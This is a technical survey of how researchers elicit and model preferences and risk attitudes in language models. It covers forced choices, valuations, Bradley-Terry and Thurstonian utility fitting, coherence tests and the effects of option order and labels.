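# Methods and artefacts in eliciting preferences and risk attitudes from language models

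## What is being measured, and four ways to ask

Large language models are programs that continue text, and people increasingly let them make decisions, such as which supplier to buy from, which investment to hold or which task to do first. Preference elicitation means giving such a model questions or tasks and inferring from its answers what it favours and how it treats risk. Most of the methods come from economics and psychology, where researchers developed them for people.

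The answers matter for practical reasons. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that someone who delegates investments to a model cannot say in advance how to settle every trade-off, so the model's default attitude to risk guides how the money is invested. Another reason is model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter for their own sake. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised to ask each model about its retirement before withdrawing it, and Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, observes that such a promise depends on being able to measure what a model prefers.

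"Preference" here means a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *AI Revealed Preferences* because it lets them study choices without taking a position on whether a model is conscious or feels pleasure.

### Utility and risk, with one gamble

A gamble that pays $100 with probability one half and nothing otherwise has an expected value, or average payoff, of $50. A risk-neutral chooser cares only about this average, so they take the gamble over any sure sum below $50 and turn it down for any larger one.

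To describe choosers who also care about the spread, economists use a utility function u, which assigns each outcome a number so that more preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU = 0.5 × u($100) + 0.5 × u($0)

In expected utility theory, a rational chooser ranks gambles by this number. Suppose a chooser has no other wealth and u is the square root of the money. Then u($100) is 10, u($0) is 0, and the gamble has an expected utility of 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so $25 is the chooser's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble. This chooser would take a sure $40, which has a utility of about 6.3, over the gamble, while the risk-neutral chooser would take the gamble.

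The square-root chooser is risk-averse, willing to give up as much as $25 of expected value to avoid the uncertainty, because the curve is concave and each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A convex curve would make the chooser risk-seeking. If u were the square of the money, for example, the certainty equivalent would be about $71.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that preferences over gambles determine u only up to a choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so "twice the utility" means nothing by itself. Preferences over sure outcomes determine only the order of the numbers, so a ranking alone carries no information about risk. Philosophers disagree about whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or only a convenient way to write preferences down. The second reading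 is enough for most of the work on language models. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) makes explicit a condition on that reading, which is that researchers should check that a fitted curve predicts the model's choices well before they interpret its shape.

### The same gamble in four forms

A researcher who wants to know which of these choosers a model resembles has at least four ways to ask.

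| Form | What the model gets | What the researcher observes | What the inference assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A: $40 for sure. B: a 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. Answer A or B. | One letter, or the probability of each letter | The letter depends on what the option offers, whatever its place or label |
| Valuation | What sure amount is exactly as good as this gamble? | A dollar figure | The figure is a point of indifference and not a calculated average |
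| Highest price | What is the most you would pay for this gamble? | A price | The model has some definite sum to pay from, and is not bargaining |
| Agent with a budget | $40 that the agent must spend through a purchasing tool, on the gamble or on a voucher worth $40 | A logged purchase | The agent understood the tool, took the stakes seriously and thought ahead to the payoff |

The risk-neutral chooser picks B, answers $50 to both questions that ask for a dollar amount, and buys the gamble. The square-root chooser picks A, answers $25 to one of those questions, and buys the voucher. Its answer to the other, the highest price it would pay, depends on how much money it starts with.

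A forced choice gives the cleanest data but the least information. Certainty equivalents of $25 and $39 both produce the answer A, so the researcher has to repeat the question with other sure amounts. A multiple price list presents these questions together, in a column of choices where only the sure amount changes. The certainty equivalent lies between the sure amounts on either side of the point where the answers switch. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, count price lists as valuations, along with directly stated values and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. In the buying version of that procedure, the chooser names a price and a random draw sets the actual price. The purchase goes through only if the draw is no higher than the named price, so naming a false price can only hurt the chooser. *LLM-Derived Preference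 Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes earlier work that used an indirect method, inferring willingness to pay for hotel features from two-way choices at varying prices.

O'Donoghue and colleagues show that noise alone can make a chooser with fixed preferences give mismatched answers across the four forms. Somebody whose certainty equivalent is a little under $40, and whose answers vary, might pick the sure $40 in 60% of forced choices and state a value below $40 in 80% of valuations. Under their most basic assumptions, stable preferences require only that both figures fall on the same side of 50%. They reanalysed 323 experiments on people, most of which had seemed to show more caution in choices than in valuations. Under their strictest assumptions about noise, they could statistically distinguish only 20% of these from stable preferences. But in other data, with choices and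 valuations from the same individuals, they rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groupings, and the deviations had no consistent direction. Averages are evidently too coarse to distinguish noise from a real difference between instruments.

The budgeted agent looks the closest to real life, but it needs the most assumptions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies games in which private and group interests conflict. An agent that cooperates may care about the other player, expect a favour in return, or be wrong about what the other player will do. An agent that looks selfish may have planned badly. The paper's statistical model gives these explanations separate parameters: how heavily the agent discounts later payoffs, how often it looks only one step ahead, how precisely it picks the better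 action, how often it repeats its last move, and how often it lapses. Without these parameters, the model would attribute every planning mistake to the agent's preferences. In the table's example, an agent that buys the voucher may be risk-averse, or may never have worked out what the gamble pays.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

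P(i) = exp(logit of i / τ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(logit of j / τ)

The model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The number τ is the temperature, which the user can usually set. If "A" and "B" are the only tokens considered and the logit for "B" is higher by 1, the model answers B 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. This frequency approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A choice frequency is therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is reported with it.

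Buchanan and Foster noticed that this rule has the same form as the random utility model, a standard economic model of choice in which a chooser adds a random shock to the utility of each option and takes the one with the largest total. The logits correspond to the fixed utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the shocks. Economists studying people have to estimate the fixed utilities from many choices, but researchers can read them directly from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and inspect. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster instead sample repeatedly and count the answers.

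The equivalence is mathematically exact, but it concerns only tokens. A logit gap in favour of "B" measures how strongly the model leans towards the letter B after this prompt. Interpreting that gap as a difference in utility between $40 and a gamble requires further assumptions, including that the scale stays constant from one prompt to the next. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge this and test whether the choices behave as a stable utility would require.

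Their set-up also limits the model to a single token. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and a second run may produce different reasoning and end on the other letter. The logits at the end of one run apply only to that run, so estimating how often the model chooses B takes many complete runs. Reasoning does not necessarily make answers less consistent, however. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 choose between pairs of life stories, sometimes in a single token and sometimes after reasoning. When they repeated pairs, the correlation between the first and second answers was 0.83 for the single token and 0.88 with reasoning.

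The correlation was 0.49 for people who saw the same pair again four weeks later, and 0.22 between two different people. People's answers vary because individuals are inconsistent and because different people want different things. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that about 20% of respondents, on average, truly preferred the story that the majority did not. Repeated draws from one model reflect only that model's inconsistency. A thousand answers to the gamble question give a very precise estimate of how one model answers one prompt, but no information about other models or even other wordings.

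*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication to analyse such answers as if they came from a thousand participants. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, for example, collected 8,830 responses, but used the same 350 prompts across eight model variants and three sets of safety instructions. Responses to the same prompt were so similar that the full set held only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, and the published error margins were about 2.3 times too narrow. Correcting for this did not change the direction of the main effects.

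### Whose preference the prompt asks for

Prompts often blur three questions. The first is what the model itself favours. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, describe two states of the world and ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The second is what the model would choose for a user who has left the decision to it, which is how Buchanan and Foster interpret their portfolio questions. The third calls for a prediction about somebody else. In one prompt, *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) supplies a user's profile, asks which of two responses that user would like better, and adds that this is "not a request for your own opinion". Abdel Haq and colleagues also wanted predictions, and prompted GPT-5.4 to act as a person in order to learn about Americans.

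A model could take the gamble when asked for its own choice, take the sure $40 on behalf of a user saving for rent, and predict that a cautious pensioner would also take the $40. These answers are consistent because they answer different questions. A problem arises when a study compares such answers as if the questions were the same. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asks the model whether people put looks before financial success when choosing a partner. It then tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and has it choose between a very attractive woman and a better-paid one. The paper counts a mismatch as a deviation from the model's stated principle. But the first answer is a belief about people in general and the second is role-play, so a model could hold steady views about both and still be counted as deviating.

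Even "the model itself" is ambiguous. Hung, following earlier work on AI welfare, distinguishes the model, the instance (one running copy) and the persona (the character the model presents). A question about shutdown could concern any of these.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it repeats and valid if it measures what it claims to. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, illustrates both with thermometers. A thermometer that shows a healthy person a normal temperature, a high fever and a chill in three successive readings is unreliable, and a better theory of fever would not fix it. A clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, so it is perfectly reliable there, but its readings are almost useless as a measure of the water's temperature.

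A model's answers can be reliable in one sense but not in another. Test-retest reliability means that the same prompt gets the same answer each time. Parallel-forms reliability means that the answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Internal consistency means that answers to different questions about the same trait agree. Setting the temperature to zero nearly guarantees test-retest reliability but doesn't improve the other two, and Lin adds that a model at that setting may be least like the model people actually use. Poor reliability also limits what any later test can show, because a measure's correlation with an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If the reliability is 0.40, the correlation can be at most about 0.63.

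Validity is harder to establish. A model that values the gamble at $50 on every run and in every wording may be risk-neutral, or it may have taken the question for an arithmetic exercise and worked out the average, a confusion Lin warns about. If the researcher tells the model more firmly what sort of answer is wanted, the answer may instead measure obedience to the instruction. Repeating the question will not separate these possibilities. Hung argues that checking an instrument's validity takes at least one other instrument, and the forced choice between the gamble and a sure $40 is an obvious candidate here. A model that says $50 and then takes the $40 has not shown itself to be risk-neutral, although a single choice may be noise.

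### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what their choices reveal, and the two often differ. For example, people report that relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job. Abdel Haq and colleagues caution against assuming that the choice shows the true preference. Somebody who considers life priceless may still forget to wear a seatbelt, and wages in dangerous jobs reflect the tastes of the unusual people who accept them.

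Researchers disagree about which experiments with language models measure "revealed" preferences. Gu and colleagues call a model's answer about a general principle a stated preference and its choice in a concrete scenario a revealed one, even if the scenario is imaginary. *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise applies "revealed preference" to choices in hypothetical moral dilemmas, and Buchanan and Foster apply it when a model picks a single letter from a menu of assets, although no purchase follows. Mazeika and colleagues use a very similar question-and-letter format but call the results stated preferences. Wang and colleagues apply the term most strictly. They object that Gu and colleagues' models faced no consequences, and in their own experiments the model must carry out the task it picks.

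Wang and colleagues have the stronger argument about what the economists' word means, since economists looked at choices because the chooser has to live with them. But their distinction is hard to maintain, because they credit Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, with assessing revealed preferences, even though the models in that work diagnosed stylised cases and no patient was affected by the result. That experiment differs from the others in how it infers preferences. Yamin and colleagues ask for a diagnosis, ask separately how probable the disease is, and then compute which losses for the two kinds of error would best explain the decisions.

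They need the probability because the same choice fits different preferences under different beliefs. Suppose a model asked to choose between "ill" and "not ill" answers "ill". If it puts the chance of disease at 20%, the answer makes sense only if the model treats a missed case as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it puts the chance at 60%, the answer makes sense even if the model minds false alarms somewhat more than missed cases. The gamble avoids this problem because its odds are given, provided that the model believes them.

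## Forced choices and the utilities fitted to them

Each forced choice yields one letter, which marks the option the model chose. Researchers combine thousands of these choices to assign a utility to each of several hundred outcomes, much as a chess federation rates players from the results of many games. Most recent studies follow the procedure that Mazeika and colleagues published in February 2025.

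### From outcomes to win rates

The researcher starts with a list of outcomes, each a short description of something that could happen. Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500, ranging from "You receive a kayak" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" to a national carbon tax and an asteroid impact. The researcher then shows the model two outcomes at a time, as Option A and Option B, and asks which it would prefer. Each prompt ends with an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B".

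The experimenters send each prompt ten times at temperature 1 with the two options in each order. They average over both orders (counterbalancing) so that a habit of answering "A" favours neither outcome. If the model picks a kayak over a fry-cook job in 14 of the 20 answers, the kayak's win rate in that pair is 70%. The repetition is unnecessary where token probabilities are available, as in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026).

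The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compares every pair of its 144 scenarios ten times, which took 102,960 calls to the model. Doing the same for 500 outcomes would take almost 1.25 million calls.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore choose pairs as they go. They first compare every outcome with the same small number of randomly chosen others and fit provisional utilities. They then query a batch of new pairs whose outcomes have similar utilities and few comparisons so far, refit the utilities, and repeat. Pairs with similar utilities are more informative because the choice between outcomes as far apart as $500,000 and $10 is easy to predict. For the same number of queries, this method predicted the models' choices better than random selection did.

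An optional last step adds the fitted model's own confident predictions to the data and refits the model. These predictions agree with the scale by construction, so they are not evidence for it.

### Two models that turn win rates into utilities

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in utilities:

log [ P(x over y) / P(y over x) ] = u(x) − u(y)

If x beats y 73% of the time, its odds of winning are about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so x sits one unit above y. If y also sits one unit above z, then x is two units above z and should beat it 88% of the time. This prediction doesn't require any direct comparisons of x and z, so the researcher can test the scale by having the model make them.

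Wang and colleagues convert their utilities to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A gap of 600 points means odds of about 32 to 1, or a win rate of 97%. In their experiment with questions from Quora, the gap between a model's most and least favoured types of question typically exceeded 600 points. They also add a constant to the equation so that a model's bias towards one position does not distort the utilities.

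The Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues use, is a random utility model whose shocks follow a normal distribution. It gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(var_x + var_y) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5. The square root of the summed variances is then 1, and Φ(0.8) is about 79%. If both variances were 2, the same difference in means would give only 66%. Fitting a separate variance for each outcome allows for descriptions that a language model treats erratically, but doubles the number of parameters to estimate. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fixes every variance at 1, which makes the statistical model behave much like Bradley-Terry.

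In both models, the distance between two utilities comes from how often the answer flips, so it is hard to estimate when answers rarely flip. An outcome that wins all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting Bradley-Terry utility, because a higher number always fits slightly better. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, where eight language models choose between 200 films, add small fictitious counts to the data to solve this. Wang and colleagues penalise large utilities instead. The top and bottom of a fitted scale therefore depend partly on which remedy the researcher chooses.

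Spacing that comes from flips also doesn't necessarily reflect attitudes to risk. If x, y and z are equally spaced, expected utility theory implies that a 50/50 gamble between x and z is as good as y, but the fitting doesn't guarantee this. Mazeika and colleagues tested it by fitting utilities to gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and comparing each one with the expected utility calculated from the fitted utilities of the gamble's prizes. The discrepancy was smaller in more capable models.

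### The early 2025 finding and its successors

Mazeika and colleagues applied the procedure to 23 models, including GPT-4o, and measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They reported that coherence rises with capability on three measures. More capable models favoured one outcome more decisively across repetitions and both orders of the options. Their fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately, and their preferences formed fewer cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triplets, while the largest models did so in under 1%.

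A linear probe (a weighted sum of a model's internal activations) could predict an outcome's fitted utility from the activations for that outcome alone, and it did better in larger models. This makes it less likely that the scale is only a by-product of placing two options side by side. It does not show what the scale measures, because a probe could presumably detect how pleasant a description sounds just as well.

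Wang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with 20 newer models. On the Quora questions, cycles were again rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). However, a strong bias towards one position also produces cycles, and some of the weaker models had that bias. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for a second set of tasks drawn from real occupations.

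Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider cycles incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable for measuring how predictable a model's choices are. But if the claim is that capable models have better-organised preferences, declining position bias is a rival explanation, and it could account for most of the trend in the occupational data.

The procedure itself still works well on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven of them, separately for religions, animals, countries and political policies. For the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%. The figure for Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, was 93.6%, about the same as for DeepSeek V3.2, so these data give little sign that only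 large models make orderly choices.

### What a good fit shows

To compute held-out accuracy, the researcher hides some pairs, fits utilities to the rest, and measures how often the model chose the outcome with the higher utility in the hidden pairs. High accuracy means that one set of utilities summarises the model's choices well, including choices not used in the fit. The hidden pairs contain the same outcomes as the visible ones, so the test does not cover new outcomes.

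Accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. Zhou and Ackerman's lists contain both 60 humans saved and one cockroach saved, a pair whose winner is easy to guess. Jee and Shaw's utilities predicted only 69% to 83% of held-out choices between films, but they had deliberately spent much of their budget on films of similar strength, where the answer is least certain. They estimate that their utilities reached 82–90% of the highest accuracy that each model's own inconsistency allowed. Accuracy relative to this ceiling is more useful than the raw percentage, which is hard to compare across different sets of outcomes.

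Cycle counts also need a benchmark. In the film data, 3.8% to 12.7% of triplets formed cycles, well below the 25% expected from coin flips and also below the 16.1% to 19.9% that Jee and Shaw got by simulating choices from the fitted Bradley-Terry utilities. The rate was probably lower than in the simulation because Jee and Shaw set the temperature to zero. The language models gave the same answer in at least 96% of repeats, whereas under Bradley-Terry a choice between options with similar utilities is nearly a coin flip.

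None of these checks can detect a consistent artefact. If a model always picks the option with the longer description, its choices contain no cycles, and utilities that rank outcomes by length predict every held-out pair. Counterbalancing the order of the options doesn't help, because the longer description is still longer after the swap. To find the problem, a researcher would have to rewrite the outcomes at different lengths.

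A single ordering can fit a model's choices well even when those choices don't express a preference. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models which of two US cities has the larger population, alongside questions of taste and morality. For three of the models, a single ordering was enough to describe the answers about cities. That ordering reflects what the model knows or believes about the cities' populations rather than a preference for large cities.

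In the film comparisons, all eight models favoured critically acclaimed but obscure films over box-office hits, in 66% to 88% of direct match-ups. Jee and Shaw found that a film's category, era, and IMDb votes and ratings explained 54% of the variation in fitted utilities. The models have a stable disposition to choose the acclaimed films, but their choices may reflect the films' reputations rather than the models' own preferences. A coherent ranking also does not imply that a model will work harder for the outcomes it ranks highest, and the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments did not.

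### One ordering or several

Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian fits both assume that a model has one underlying ordering, which noise sometimes obscures. Chawla and colleagues argue that many models have several. Suppose that on each run a model is equally likely to follow one of three orderings: x > y > z, y > z > x, or z > x > y. Each run is coherent, but in the pooled answers x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each two-thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in the eighteenth century.

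To see whether noise alone could explain the inconsistencies, they used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if x beats y 70% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time, x beats z at least 80% of the time. They measured how far the models fell short of this across all triplets of 50 items, and compared the result with simulated choices whose probabilities depended only on the gap between the two items' scores. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the shortfall was larger than the simulation could produce. It remained when they analysed each prompt wording and each option order separately.

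Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the data under any noise that is independent and identical for every item. This conclusion depends on the noise being identical. They list Thurstone's model among those that must satisfy the condition, but this is generally true only when all variances are equal. Take three outcomes with means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 3.9. The first beats the second 99% of the time and the second beats the third 69% of the time, but the first beats the third only 84% of the time, so the condition fails even though there is a single ordering. This test therefore does not rule out the version that Mazeika and colleagues fit, which has a separate variance for each outcome. The simulation also uses each item's average win rate as its score, which is only an approximation.

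Cycles in the majority choices are stronger evidence, because a Thurstonian model with independent utilities can produce them only through sampling error. Chawla and colleagues give an example from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b favoured sacrificing a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

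Their alternative is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. On each choice, the mixture selects ordering k with probability π_k. With probability α_k the answer is then a coin flip, and otherwise it follows that ordering's own utilities:

P(x over y) = sum over k of π_k × [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × P_k(x over y) ]

With up to five orderings, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry scale in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and on a factual task about the half-lives of isotopes. The effective number of orderings in the moral dilemmas ranged from 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for the human data. The 4.9 is close to the maximum of five, and the method became unreliable at five orderings in simulations, so the figure is better read as "many" than as a count.

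The human orderings make sense. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protects doctors and executives at the expense of those two groups. The interpretation is less certain for the language models. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B had about three orderings, two of which place Denver third while the dominant one places it forty-first. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it shows that a model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices failed the test for a single ordering although the fitted mixture contained only one, so something other than multiple orderings must be causing its inconsistencies. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate multiple orderings from correlated noise, and that they have no independent check on the orderings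 they infer.

Fitted utilities can mislead because they average over runs. If a model follows one ordering on 60% of runs and nearly the reverse on the rest, the fitted scale will show weak preferences, even though each run would have shown strong ones. A user receives one answer from one run, so the scale can understate the preferences behind that answer.

### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object to the early 2025 finding for a different reason. They argue that researchers can fit utilities to almost any fixed set of choices, and that the better test of coherent values is whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved A to B.

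Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write six variants of each, three worse and three better, by changing the intensity of one property. For instance, a variant could improve the quality of a generator but not increase the number of generators from one to five. People reviewed the seven-step ladders, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked that each step was a real improvement, which left 100 ladders. They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, at temperature zero. A ladder passes against a statement if its win rate never falls from one step to the next.

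Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these sequences passed on average, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models did understand the ladders, since they picked the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. The steps also affected the models' choices when they were compared with other statements. A regression that used a ladder's step to predict held-out choices scored 91.8% on a measure where 50% is chance, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the steps.

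The results also did not follow model size within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. The table gives the share of sequences that passed.

| GPT-5.4 version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three versions, and the middle one did best in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Reasoning also did not help every model. The pass rate of one version of GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on.

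These numbers weaken the claim that coherence comes with scale, but the pass rate alone is a poor measure of coherence because one small dip anywhere in seven steps counts as a failure. If a model's true win rates at two neighbouring steps are 50% and 60%, the observed rate will fall from the first to the second about one time in five with 20 independent trials at each. A chooser with stable but noisy preferences would therefore score well below the near-100% that Ajayi and colleagues expect of a coherent model. Repeated answers vary less at temperature zero, so this noise probably explains only some of the failures.

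A model can also pass this measure without responding to the steps. If it rejects every version of an outcome, its win rate is zero throughout, and it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of sequences with a statistically reliable upward trend, 58%. A version of GLM-4.5 without any training as an assistant had the lowest pass rate, but 87% of its sequences had such a trend. Some of the difference in pass rate between these two models may reflect how gradually they respond rather than how coherent they are.

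Zhou and Ackerman appear to have found the opposite. Within each religion, species or country, their fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. But their outcomes stated the number outright, so a model only had to compare two figures, and each utility pooled many comparisons, which smooths out local reversals. Ajayi and colleagues looked for reversals against one statement at a time. A model can pass Zhou and Ackerman's test and still fail this one, which is more relevant to predicting a particular choice.

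## Option order and answer labels

The order and labels of the options in a forced choice can both affect a language model's answer. The basic check is to ask each question twice, with the options swapped the second time. A model that chooses based on the content of the options changes its letter after the swap. If the choice is between a sure $40 and a gamble, a model that answers A both times has picked each option once.

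The overall share of A answers is a poor substitute for swapping the options, because it can hide order effects. Suppose a model repeats its letter after the swap on 40% of questions, and the repeated letter is A in half of them and B in the rest. Its total share of A is exactly 50%, even though order determined its choice on 40% of questions. If A were the repeated letter in 75% of those questions, its total share would still be only 60%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that when every option appears equally often in every position, the imbalance between letters equals the flip rate (the share of questions where the chosen option changes with the order) multiplied by the imbalance among those questions alone.

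### Place or letter

A model that keeps answering A may favour either the first position or the letter itself. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these positional bias and token-level bias. It moved the correct answer between positions A to D and found that some models avoided D. The experiment could not separate the two biases because the fourth option was always labelled D.

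To separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its label, a researcher also has to use prompts in which B comes first. With two options, this takes four prompts. The table gives invented log-odds of choosing a gamble over a sure amount.

| | Gamble labelled A | Gamble labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble first | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gamble second | −0.5 | −1.5 |

If the effects are additive, the average of the four numbers, 0.5, is the preference for the gamble. Half the difference between the row averages, 1.5, is the advantage of coming first, and half the difference between the column averages, 0.5, is the advantage of the letter A. The ordinary swap uses only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Their average is also 0.5, so the swap recovers the preference, but it gives only the combined bias of 2. The ordinary swap is therefore enough to remove the bias, but the other two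 prompts matter to anyone hoping to fix the problem by changing the labels.

Researchers disagree about whether the position of an answer or its label causes the larger bias, and *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. Zheng and colleagues argued in 2024 that the letters were mainly responsible, because removing them reduced a measure of GPT-3.5's imbalance between answers from 5.5 to 1.0. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found the opposite on Ukrainian legal exam questions. The researchers hid each question, showed models only the four answers, and changed the labels from Latin letters to Cyrillic letters or digits. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first answer 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time, so its aversion to the first position did not depend on the label. It picked the last answer 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of the time, so its preference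 for the last position depended somewhat on the label. Buchanan and Foster also tried random tokens as labels for their portfolios and saw no meaningful difference. The newer evidence points towards position, but it covers few models, and a model's bias on exam answers need not match its bias on gambles.

### Two identical options

If A and B describe the same gamble, no preference can favour either, so any lean between them must be an artefact. Buchanan and Foster ran this test with 170 hypothetical portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and offered each one against itself. They score the result with a reflexivity index:

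R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

An even split scores 1, and a model that is certain to give one letter scores 0. At a score of R, the favoured letter's share is 1 − R/2, so the best score, 0.836 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to an average split of 58% to 42%. Most models scored far lower. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000, as did Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.009, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.072. Among the open-weight models, only Gemma 4 favoured the second option.

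The scores for the OpenAI and Anthropic models come from 20 sampled answers per question, not from logits. A fair coin would average only about 0.82 on such a test, because 20 tosses rarely split evenly. This doesn't affect scores near zero, but it would matter when comparing a good sampled score with a good score from logits.

The scores also depend on the prompt. Ministral 3 8B scored 0.088 with the main wording and 0.725 when the same portfolios appeared in a compact table. The same change lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 0.797 to 0.487. The identical-options test is therefore informative about a particular study only if it uses that study's wording and layout.

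Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, go further and remove the content altogether. They send a model many meaningless prompts, record how often it picks each position, and treat the result as a bias that is independent of any set of questions. This takes little compute, but it assumes that the bias is the same on empty prompts as on real ones. Gemma 4's results show that such an assumption can fail badly even when the bias is measured with identical portfolios instead of empty prompts. Its reflexivity score of 0.000 implies an average gap of more than 10 logits between two copies of the same portfolio. On the questions that Buchanan and Foster used to estimate risk attitudes, where the portfolios differed, its average bias was only about 0.6. Gemma 4 may have a strong position bias in exact ties that hardly affects its other choices.

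### When position changes the choice

The logit gap between A and B can be modelled as the sum of a preference and a position bias. When the options are swapped, the model chooses the same letter only if the bias is larger than the preference. A bias of 2 overrides a preference of 1 whenever the less preferred option is in the favoured position, but it cannot override a preference of 6.

Buchanan and Foster's data follow this pattern. They counted position as deciding a pair when a language model's more probable letter was the same in both orders. This happened in none of the 1,260 dominance pairs, where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of the trade-off pairs, where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of the equal-utility pairs, where the two portfolios had the same utility according to a fitted model. The average strength of preference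 fell from 6.1 logits for dominance pairs to 4.2 for trade-offs and 1.8 for equal-utility pairs.

| Model | Reflexivity | Trade-offs decided by position | Equal-utility pairs decided by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 4% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 20% | 53% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 18% | 27% |
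| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 14% | 38% |

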